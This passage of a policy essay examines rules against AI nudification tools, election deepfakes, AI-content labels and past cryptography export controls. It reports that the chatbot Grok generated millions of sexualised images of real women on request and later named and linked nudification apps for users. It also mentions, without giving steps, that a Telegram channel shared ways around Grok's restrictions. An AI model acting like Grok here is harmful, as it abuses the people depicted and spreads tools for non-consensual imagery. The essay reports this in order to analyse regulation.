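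Patane (2026), in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the analysis firm Graphika, explains how the advertisers get past Meta's checks. They promise "spicy" or "naughty" videos instead of nudes, run the same campaign through many Facebook pages and web addresses, and show Meta's automated checks a harmless page while sending users to the app. Some promoters also hid advertisements in PDF files on university and government websites to rank well in search results.

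Even a complete ban on advertising might not reduce use much. Display advertisements accounted for only 2.7 per cent of visits to the ten largest sites in ISD's study, compared with 25 per cent from search engines and 52.5 per cent from people who went directly to the site. Some of those direct visitors may have first learned of the site from an advertisement, but targeting search still looks more promising. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer users away from the tools, and they sent a similar letter to payment companies.

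App stores are the clearest case of a supplier reducing availability. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Users had downloaded them more than 705 million times, though many probably wanted other features. Both companies removed dozens after the press reported the count. ISD could still find such apps easily in March 2026, but by June it no longer found them with the same searches on both stores. Developers may have changed their wording again since then, and people can still use the websites.

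Removal works less well for the models themselves. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models, according to reporting that Ding and colleagues cite. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it at home even if both sites remove it.

### The Grok episode

The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The requests surged in late December 2025, just after Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, gave it a feature for editing images. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction such as "put a bikini on her", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same thread.

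The state's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in the Minnesota case, cites a study which estimated that Grok produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. That is about 11,400 images an hour, while Bloomberg reported more than 6,700 an hour. Neither figure is a count of nudes, because many users asked for bikinis or transparent clothing.

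X users could try Grok on impulse without visiting a separate website, which probably drew in people who would never have searched for a nudification app. The abuse was also more public, because the targeted woman and her followers could see the result under her own post. ISD found requests that seemed meant to humiliate the woman as much as to arouse anyone.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and mobile app. On 14 January, xAI added safeguards against undressing people. ISD says Grok then appeared to stop producing the requested content, although in late March ISD could still find sexualised images from December on X.

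Requests also fell. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. About 33,000 of them came in February and 15,000 in March. Most of the others came between the end of December and 11 January, so the surge ended before the safeguards of 14 January. The subscription rule, fading news coverage or boredom may explain much of the fall. The safeguards still matter because most requests in February and March did not produce an image.

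Some users looked for other ways to get the images. A Telegram channel with thousands of members shared ways around Grok's restrictions. Patane saw X users ask Grok which app had made an altered picture or which one was best, and Grok answered with names and links. It is unclear how many people followed them. ISD's traffic figures for the dedicated sites are averages for December to March, so they cannot show whether those sites gained users when xAI tightened its rules in January.

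xAI could stop most of the output because it runs the model on its own computers, and public pressure could work because it is a well-known company that depends on other well-known companies. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the images, according to a letter that NBC News reported on in April 2026. The operators of a dedicated nudification site have less to lose, since they would have no business left if they complied.

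### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota's legislature passed a ban on nudification tools with only one vote against, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. The ban forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software to let users nudify images with it or to nudify images for them. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The ban covers only images realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part is that person's. Companies can be fined $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

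This is an infrastructure rule that applies regardless of the user's intentions and before anyone shares the image. Ding and colleagues note that it covers the services people use, not the underlying models, so a developer that only publishes an open-weight model seems to fall outside it.

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. Its main argument is that the law is overbroad, meaning that it bans a great deal of lawful expression along with the abuse. The company told the court that the state probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and sharing nudes of others without consent, according to MPR News (2026). But it said the law also catches satire, art and science, and it included scantily clad pictures of Donald Trump and of Musk as examples. Fortune (2026) reports three more specific complaints:

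- The ban applies even if the person in the image agreed to it or made it.
- Its definition of an intimate part includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public.
- It gives no protection to a company that tries in good faith to prevent such images.

Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, dislikes nudification apps but agrees with xAI about the law. He compares that law with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. A law that restricts speech because of its content must generally serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The older law passed that test because it required intent and a lack of consent, and had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, journalism and scientific research.

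The state replied that xAI wants the court to strike down the whole law before anyone has enforced it. To win such a case, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones, which the state says it has not come close to doing. The state also argued that any free-speech interest belongs to Grok's users, not xAI, and that the company could avoid the problem by adjusting its tool. xAI's complaint gave the example of kindergarten teachers using Grok to make dinosaur colouring pages, but the ban does not apply to images of dinosaurs, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026).

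The ban appears to stop any company from making a realistic nude image of a woman at her own request. Because it covers only realistic images, it allows an obvious cartoon of a politician but may not allow a convincing satirical picture. Blocking these uses adds to L, the loss to legitimate users, although such uses are probably rare compared with the abuse.

Copying the older law's consent requirement would fix the legal problem but could leave the ban easy to evade. The older law applies to the person who shares an image, who usually knows whether the woman agreed. A nudification site's operator knows only what the customer says, and could just ask him to tick a box confirming her consent. Arkansas instead lets its attorney general sue the provider of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make a deepfake. Tennessee's law applies to tools designed for making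 the images, so it would cover a dedicated nudification site but probably not a general chatbot like Grok. Either approach burdens lawful users less than Minnesota's ban does, and Arkansas's also gives general-purpose companies a reason to keep their safeguards working.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's law on 31 July and again on 4 September. His reasons, quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), were that xAI would have sued sooner if it truly feared irreparable harm and that the public interest favoured the state. Neither point settles whether the law is constitutional. On 9 September he also refused to suspend it during xAI's appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026). A federal appeals court has since put the law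 on hold, as CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports.

The law changed xAI's conduct while it was in force. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in the state before the ruling of 4 September. The anonymous operators' response is less clear. Comparing visits to their sites from Minnesota and neighbouring states, before and after 1 August, would help show whether the ban reduced nudification or moved it elsewhere.

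### Where users went after the UK age checks

Britain's age checks are an example of users moving elsewhere. Since 25 July 2025, websites that show pornography to people in the UK have had to use effective checks, such as facial age estimation, to keep children out. Pornhub, the world's most visited pornography site, complied. The BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* (2025) reports that, by the site's own count, its British visitors fell by 77 per cent within about three months. Google searches for the site fell by almost half.

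Some of those visitors had only disguised their location. A virtual private network, or VPN, can make a user in Leeds appear to be in Amsterdam, where no British check applies. Ofcom believes about 1.5 million people a day used VPNs in July, after the rules took effect, and the number later fell to about one million. These figures include people who used VPNs for reasons other than avoiding the checks.

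Others went to sites that ignored the rules. Pornhub's parent company, Aylo, said that some of these sites had grown "exponentially". The BBC could not verify this, and Aylo has an interest in the claim because it wants phones and computers, not websites, to check ages. But Ofcom supported part of the claim in November 2025, when it opened investigations into 20 more pornography sites and said it had chosen them partly because some had gained many users since the checks began.

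However, the move was far from complete. Ofcom reports that overall visits to pornography sites fell by almost a third in the first three months, though some of the fall must come from VPN users whose visits no longer looked British. The ten most popular sites all check ages, and more than three-quarters of daily traffic to the top 100 goes to sites that do. Aylo estimates there are 240,000 adult platforms, and Ofcom was investigating 76 sites and apps of all kinds in November 2025. Ofcom cannot pursue them all, but it can concentrate on the most popular ones.

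As with pornography, people who want nudification apps can switch to services that the rules don't reach. A rule that changes Grok or Apple's store may leave hundreds of smaller sites untouched, and a man who wants a fake nude of a colleague can get one from any of them. An even larger share of users could switch than with pornography, because most of the leading pornography sites complied, while ISD found only two nudification sites with real age checks and few that British users could not reach.

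Pornhub's users probably have more reason than Grok's to look for another supplier. Many adults leave Pornhub because they don't want to show their face or identity documents to a pornography site, but they have a habit of watching pornography, which is legal for them. Many people who asked Grok for a bikini picture probably had no habit of making such pictures, and some would not have bothered to find a specialist site, create an account and pay. For them, restricting the mainstream tool may end the behaviour.

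The rules also have different aims. Ofcom wants to stop children from stumbling across pornography, so an adult who switches to a VPN does not undermine that aim. A ban on nudification is meant to protect the person in the photograph, who is no safer if the customer makes the same image on another site.

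## Election deepfake laws and labels on AI content

A campaign that airs a fake video of its opponent is much easier to find than the operator of a nudification site, because it buys airtime and broadcast political ads in the United States must name their sponsor. A rule on users is therefore more likely to influence campaigns than people on anonymous forums. But such a rule also restricts political speech, which American courts protect more strongly than most other kinds.

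### What the state laws forbid

Congress has not regulated AI in election campaigns. Many states have, but Shapanka argues in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that no consensus has emerged among their laws. Typical laws cover realistic fake images, audio or video of a candidate and apply only for a set period before a vote. They usually allow fakes that carry a disclosure, and many exempt satire.

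In Minnesota it is a crime to knowingly distribute a deceptive deepfake within 90 days before an election in order to influence voters, as AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* explains. California's AB 2839 applied for 120 days before an election and sometimes for 60 days afterwards. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, it covered only people who acted with malice. The law did not apply to people who disclosed that the candidate's words or image were fake, and satire also needed a label.

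Nobody seems to have published a count of prosecutions under these laws. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that candidates have started hiring lawyers themselves. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, received a cease-and-desist demand. Such threats often come too late to help, because a court can seldom decide a case in the last weeks of a campaign and a fine after polling day does not change the result. In Becker's terms, the gain may be a seat in Congress, while the penalty is late and uncertain.

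Even so, an uncertain penalty may influence professionals. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants, influencers and other creators often make their use of AI obvious to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The study does not separate the two motives, so the fear of looking dishonest could explain much of this behaviour without any law.

### Court rulings in California and Minnesota

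On 17 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 2839 and AB 2655, the second of which required social media companies to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical deepfakes of Democrats, sued the same day. One of his videos used a fake version of Kamala Harris's voice to call her the "ultimate diversity hire". About two weeks later Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

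Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025, so the infrastructure rule was no easier to defend than the use restriction. He found that the use restriction, AB 2839, "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). He ruled that the infrastructure rule, the platform law, conflicted with Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites.

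California appealed in September 2025. Kohls's side filed its answer in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by his lawyers at HLLI. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, does not seem to have ruled yet.

Minnesota's law has survived so far, but no court has held that it is constitutional. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked for an order suspending it, and in February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to grant one, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). X sued separately, and in December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that it could not rely on Section 230 because it had not shown that it was likely to break the law. X's lawyer had admitted that the company does not distribute deepfakes to injure a candidate or sway an election, according to MediaPost's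 *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The judge had earlier put X's free-speech claims on hold until the appeals court decided Kohls's case.

The law survived X's challenge because it requires intent, but that requirement is also its main weakness. As FindLaw points out, it means users may face charges but X probably won't. The law therefore doesn't require X to remove a fake, even though X could do so within minutes.

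The challengers to these laws publish under their own names or well-known brands. Kohls, X and the satire site the Babylon Bee all had something to lose by disobeying, as the Club for Growth did with robocalls. Restricting satire also burdens legitimate users more here than it did with sexual deepfakes, because mocking politicians is a normal part of an election.

### What the fakes of 2024 were for

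Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024, which the magazine WIRED had collected. Their article, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 involved no deceptive intent, including some parodies and chatbots' mistakes. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve campaign materials, not to mislead. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to speak to voters.

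Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that something similar to each of the other 39 could have been made without AI for at most a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. One edited Indian video cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the American election, found "cheap fakes" like this, made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content.

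If these estimates are right, a law that covers only AI-made fakes costs a determined deceiver a few hundred dollars at most, because he can hire an actor or edit a real recording instead. Such switching could cancel most of the law's benefit. The added cost matters more to someone who wants to make thousands of different fakes. The man who made the fake Biden robocall for the New Hampshire primary said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

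The database contains only the 78 cases that journalists noticed, so it probably leaves out the most successful deceptions. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and election laws would do little about those. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, which limits how many votes any fake can change. This is plausible for a polarised country like the United States, but their data do not measure votes.

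### The 2026 midterms

AI advertising was much more visible two years later. By 11 October 2026 campaigns and their allies had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated political advertisements, an average of about $620,000 each, according to a Wesleyan Media Project count cited in Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). Raw Story describes Republicans and their allies as flooding the campaign with AI advertisements. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) reports that the attack advertisements featured defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

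These sponsors spent heavily and in public, so a use restriction could plausibly have changed what they did. They spent $620,000 per advertisement, so they could have afforded to make a fake without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that distributing misinformation is harder than making it, and the spending seems consistent with that.

The count includes AI-generated advertisements whether or not they were deceptive, and it stops three weeks before the vote. Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect on voters was still unknown in late October. Comparing how many of these advertisements ran in states with and without a deepfake law would be a useful test, though the numbers would also depend on where the close races were, because campaigns concentrate their money there.

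### Duties to label AI content

Labelling rules are less restrictive than bans, because the maker may publish anything that carries a notice. Since September 2025 China has required both visible labels and hidden markings on AI-generated text, audio, images and video. It penalises people who remove the labels and people who falsely label human work as AI-generated, according to Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*

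Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main duties. Companies that provide AI generators must put machine-readable markings in the generators' output, which is an infrastructure rule. Those who use AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it, which is a use restriction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

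The disclosure duty exempts individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. It therefore binds campaigns and advertising agencies but may not cover someone who posts fake war footage from home. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks such as election manipulation. It lists prominent labels as one way to do this but does not strictly require them. In the United States, California also requires AI content to be marked and disclosed, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues.

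### How much content carries a label

Researchers have tested platforms by uploading AI-generated files and checking whether a label appears. Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI for its 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten tools in September 2026.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's audit | Labelled by September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues |
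|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

Instagram may have improved, but the tests used different tools, and the later test was small. When Indicator ran its audit, Meta did not seem to be adding the standard markings to files from its own generator.

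These tests are easy for the platforms, because nobody tried to hide anything. Of the 17 files, 15 carried markings that free tools could detect, and platforms still missed many of them. TikTok labelled neither of the two files from OpenAI. The platforms also stripped most of the markings during upload, so someone who downloads a fake and posts it elsewhere may pass on an unmarked copy. A user can also remove the markings by taking a screenshot.

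Rijsbosch and colleagues also studied what ordinary users see, collecting 10,722 posts in late August 2026 and examining 500 by hand. Among posts found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33 per cent) had a platform label. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. Posts found with terms such as "madewithai" had labels more often, perhaps because people who announce that they use AI also tick the disclosure box or leave the AI markings intact.

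The sample is small and comes from the weeks after Article 50 took effect, when older systems still had extra time to comply, so it is weak evidence of whether the law works. It also leaves out fakes that the researchers could not recognise, so the true share of deepfakes with a label is probably lower than 33 per cent.

### How labels can help unlabelled fakes

Suppose only honest people label their AI content. Viewers who get used to seeing labels may then take a missing label as a sign that an image is real. This inference is partly reasonable. If g is the share of images that are genuine and r is the share of AI images that carry a label, the chance that an unlabelled image is genuine is:

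P = g / (g + (1 − g)(1 − r))

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 realistic images are genuine and 200 are AI-generated. Without labels, any one image has an 80 per cent chance of being genuine. If the makers of 120 harmless AI images label them and the makers of the other 80, which are malicious, do not, then 800 of the 880 unlabelled images are genuine, or 91 per cent.

If viewers believe images in proportion to these odds, the labels raise the number of malicious fakes they believe from 64 to 73 out of 80. Viewers also stop being fooled by the 120 harmless images, so the total number of fakes they believe falls from 160 to 73. The labels make viewers better informed on average but still help the people who meant harm.

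### What the experiments found

The idea comes from research on fact-checking labels. In a 2020 experiment that Pawelczyk and colleagues cite, warnings lowered belief in labeled headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unlabeled ones by 0.011.

Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI images. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, half with AI images and half with real news photographs, and asked whether the event in each post had happened. A control group saw no labels. The other participants saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of the six AI images.

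In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with AI images or photographs. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw labels with deliberate mistakes. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 people, and *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images.

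| Experiment | Effect on content with a label | Effect on content without one |
|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Belief fell by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 standard deviations) | Belief rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations) |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | People rejected 84.9% of false claims, against 82.1% without a label, but also believed fewer true claims | People believed more false claims that came with real photographs |
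| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Images seemed less authentic, and people believed the posts less even when they were true | Images seemed more authentic |
| *It Works When It Works* | Images seemed less human-made, but no less true | Close to zero |

Most of these experiments found the backfire effect, but it was small where they measured it. In the German experiment, it also mainly increased belief in real photographs, which is good. The rise for unlabelled AI images alone was 0.011, which was not statistically significant. *It Works When It Works* suggests why the total effect could be near zero. Seeing labels made people think unlabelled images were more authentic but also made them more sceptical in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

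The finding about real photographs may be the more worrying one, because a real photograph with a false caption is a cheap fake of the kind that outnumbered AI fakes in 2024. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones, using a score from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score for telling true claims from false ones is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone who is as likely to reject a true claim as to accept a false one, that is a drop from about 59 per cent of claims judged correctly to 58 per cent. Labels did not make people better at this task, and may have made them very slightly worse.

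Combining the German estimates with the audit gives a rough idea of the net effect of labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 29 deepfakes without a label for every 14 with one. Multiplying 14 by 0.091, the more exact figure for the fall in belief in labelled fakes, gives about 1.3. Multiplying 29 by 0.011, the rise in belief in unlabelled ones, gives about 0.3. On these figures, labels reduce belief in fakes overall. They could still increase harm if each unlabelled fake does more than four times as much harm as each labelled one, which is possible because the people who avoid labels probably include the worst offenders. The calculation also assumes that the effects in a short survey carry over to months of scrolling.

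A label may also change what people think of a message without making it less persuasive. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested several labels on 7,579 Americans, and every label reduced belief in misleading AI images. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a study of 1,601 Americans, found that an AI-written policy argument was about as persuasive with a label disclosing that AI wrote it as without one. A voter can know that an attack ad is AI-generated and still dislike the candidate because of it.

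Labels also hurt honest makers, in part by leading people to disbelieve their true claims. Some studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that posts with AI labels get less engagement, which gives creators a reason not to disclose. A charity that labels an AI illustration may lose readers to one that leaves its AI illustration unlabeled.

### The case for labels anyway

Supporters of labels can reply that most AI content is not malicious. Half of the election cases from 2024 involved no deception, and many people who post realistic AI videos want views and would disclose that the videos are AI-generated if a platform asked. In the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, creators themselves applied 42 per cent of the AI labels on Instagram and 37 per cent of those on TikTok. A disclosure rule reaches these compliant users with little effort. About 76 per cent of viewers who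 saw labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues would like to have them on real platforms.

A platform that requires labels on AI content can also remove or demote an unlabelled fake of a candidate without deciding whether its message is true or which party it helps. X bans some kinds of manipulated media but has no general rule requiring creators to label AI content, so a missing label alone does not give it grounds to act.

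Some evidence suggests that platforms act against AI content, but it does not establish that they do so because of disclosure rules. From January 2025 to September 2026, about 9 per cent of the moderation decisions that Instagram reported to an EU database concerned synthetic media, and Instagram removed or demoted nearly all of that content. The database does not show how many of these posts had broken a labelling rule. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked the deepfakes in their study two to four weeks later, only four had disappeared, and two of those had carried a label.

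Platforms could also label genuine material. In the fact-checking research, adding a "Verified" label to true headlines stopped people from placing extra trust in unlabeled ones, because a missing label no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. YouTube now shows "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose embedded records confirm that a camera recorded them. For this to work widely, most cameras and phones would have to create such records, and platforms would have to stop deleting them. Until then, a genuine video from a witness with an old phone would look suspicious.

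## Export controls on cryptography

A labelling rule constrains only the companies it covers, and the United States faced the same problem decades earlier when it tried to control encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law long classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a government licence to sell it abroad, but anyone inside the country could buy and use it.

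The government wanted to keep foreign states, terrorists and criminals from hiding their messages from American intelligence agencies, but the controls applied to the companies that made and sold encryption rather than to those groups, which makes them an infrastructure rule. Unlike phone calls into the United States, encryption had no chokepoint under American control, because a German bank could buy it from a German firm.

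In the 1990s, companies could usually avoid the licensing process by weakening the encryption in their products. Export versions of web browsers and other mass-market software typically used 40-bit keys, while American customers could get 128-bit keys.

The controls also affected researchers. In the 1970s an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned a professional society of engineers that a conference talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The talk was about public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key. The researchers gave it anyway, after the university's lawyers looked into the matter, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application.

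### What a 40-bit key protects against

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An eavesdropper who knows the encryption method but not the key can try every value. If the eavesdropper's computers test r keys a second, the longest the search can take is:

time = 2ⁿ / r

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which is not many for a computer. Each extra bit doubles the time a full search takes. The table shows that time at two invented speeds. On average, the eavesdropper would find the key halfway through the search.

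| Key length | Possible keys | At 1 million keys a second | At 1 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,300 years | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ years | 1.1 × 10²² years |

The 56-bit row is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the usual choice for American businesses. A 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ (about 300 trillion trillion) times as long to find as a 40-bit key. Faster computers therefore soon made 40-bit keys useless, with no practical effect on 128-bit ones.

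The search for a key can be split among many computers, each testing its own share of the keys, so a thousand computers that each test a million keys a second are as fast as one that tests a billion. An intelligence agency could read 40-bit traffic in bulk, but a university or criminal group with enough ordinary computers could read some of it too. Weakening the export version therefore exposed foreign customers to these groups as well as to the NSA.

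### Who was bound

American companies obeyed the controls, but foreign companies did not have to. Foreign governments often had controls of their own. The people the American controls were meant to hamper could buy from both American and foreign companies.

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) looked for encryption products made outside the United States by searching the web and trade magazines and asking for leads on specialist mailing lists. By May 1999 they had found 805 products from 35 countries, including 139 from the United Kingdom and 104 from Germany. At least 167 of the 805 used methods stronger than DES. One of those methods, IDEA, has a 128-bit key and was developed in Switzerland, so controls on American exporters could not have stopped its spread.

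Seventeen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) tried to repeat the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They found 865 products from 55 countries, including the United States. Of these, 546 came from outside the United States, compared with 805 in the earlier survey.

| Survey | Products from outside the US | Countries outside the US | US products |
|---|---|---|---|
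| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | not recounted |
| February 2016 | 546 | 54 | 319 |

The American share of the products found fell from 59 per cent in 1997 to 37 per cent in 2016. The surveys may have searched in different ways, so the fall may not mean that the market moved abroad. The Schneier survey contains very few of the products found in 1999. Hoffman and colleagues also focused more on finding new products than on rechecking old ones, so their list may include some no longer on sale.

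The surveys show that a determined offender could get strong encryption without an American supplier, since one good product is enough and there were at least 167. Schneier (1999) wrote in *International Cryptography* that the government first argued that foreign products did not exist, and then, when surveys found hundreds, that they were no good. He called the second argument nonsense. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average. But a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA suggested that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed, and found that customers had no good way to check.

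A count of products is weak evidence of how many people used them, because a Swiss program with 200 customers and a browser with millions each count as one. About four-fifths of the foreign products in 1999 were also not on the list of strong ones.

### What American companies lost

Brokat, a German company, sold internet banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. The company barely existed in 1994, but by 1998 it had 250 employees, half of the European internet banking market and enough American customers to justify a US office. Encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less, so the controls had cost American companies much more in sales of other products than in sales of encryption.

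The example comes from a report by a subcommittee of the President's Export Council, which advises on increasing American exports. The subcommittee called the harm to American industry "palpable", but said that differences in encryption controls were not the only serious factor in commercial success. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. Industry's forecasts of lost sales need the same caution, because the companies that made them wanted the controls removed.

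Evidence from less interested parties supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The Commerce Department and the NSA, which had reasons to defend the controls, found that American software still dominated world markets in 1996. They accepted that foreign products labeled as having stronger encryption could hurt American competitiveness, and that customers sometimes chose products because of those labels. Some foreign sellers also advertised that American products came with red tape and weak encryption.

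The number of foreign cryptography products rose by 149, or about 23 per cent, in the 17 months before May 1999. The controls may have caused some of that growth, but the internet was also growing quickly, and companies everywhere wanted to protect email and private networks. Hoffman and colleagues said they lacked the economic data to explain the growth.

Brokat's success is an example of the controls displacing sales. German banks that wanted strong encryption bought it from a German company, and the American government was no better able to read the banks' traffic than if Netscape had been free to sell to them.

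### The case that the controls worked

Most people, including most criminals, use whatever encryption comes with their phone, browser or email program. A few American companies made much of that software, so a rule that kept strong encryption out of their products could leave many suspects' messages readable, even though anyone who looked could find something better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police and intelligence agencies want to read the messages of 1,000 people. Fifty of them install a strong foreign program, and the other 950 use the software that came with their computers. The survey of foreign products shows that the controls failed against the 50, but they could still have worked on the 950.

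The government argued that the controls could be effective because a core group of leading companies supplied much of the world's cryptography, and because the other countries with strong industries mostly shared American security concerns. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA gives this some support. It found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. The study's concern was lost sales, but weaker software would also have helped an agency that wanted to read other people's messages.

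*September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, by Susan Landau and Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, explains that police and intelligence agencies came to rely on electronic eavesdropping as telecommunications improved, and expected commercial cryptography to deprive them of sources. The controls also affected how widely Americans could use privacy technology, a main subject of Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). A company that must weaken its product for foreign customers has to maintain two versions or sell the weak one to everybody. Both writers worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in exporting.

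American courts publish a yearly report on court-authorised wiretaps, which since 2000 has recorded how often investigators met encryption. In the early years they met it in at most a few dozen of more than a thousand wiretaps a year, and it did not stop them from learning what people had said. Strong encryption was by then legal to export and easy to obtain, but few suspects used it because telephones did not encrypt calls from end to end unless the user bought something extra. This supports the idea that defaults matter more than availability. It also suggests that ending the controls did little immediate harm to the police, though investigators may not have sought wiretaps when they knew that a suspect used encryption, and the reports would not cover those cases.

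Even if the controls delayed encryption by default, it is hard to say by how long or how useful the delay was. The intelligence agencies have not published what they learned from 40-bit messages. Millions of people who wanted to keep a credit card number or a medical record private also had the same weak encryption as the 950 suspects in the example, because they used the same software.

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, weighed these arguments. Its committee of lawyers, computer scientists and people with intelligence experience concluded that widespread use of cryptography was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the report recommended promoting commercial encryption, letting companies export DES, and progressively relaxing export controls without ending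 them. Moving from 40-bit to 56-bit keys would have made searching for a key take 65,536 times as long, which would have protected customers from most thieves of the time while leaving the NSA some chance of breaking the encryption.

### The relaxations of 1996 and 2000

President Clinton signed an executive order on 15 November 1996 that led to the transfer of commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. The government also pressed companies to build in key recovery, a way for someone other than the user to obtain the key, so that the authorities could read encrypted data with legal permission.

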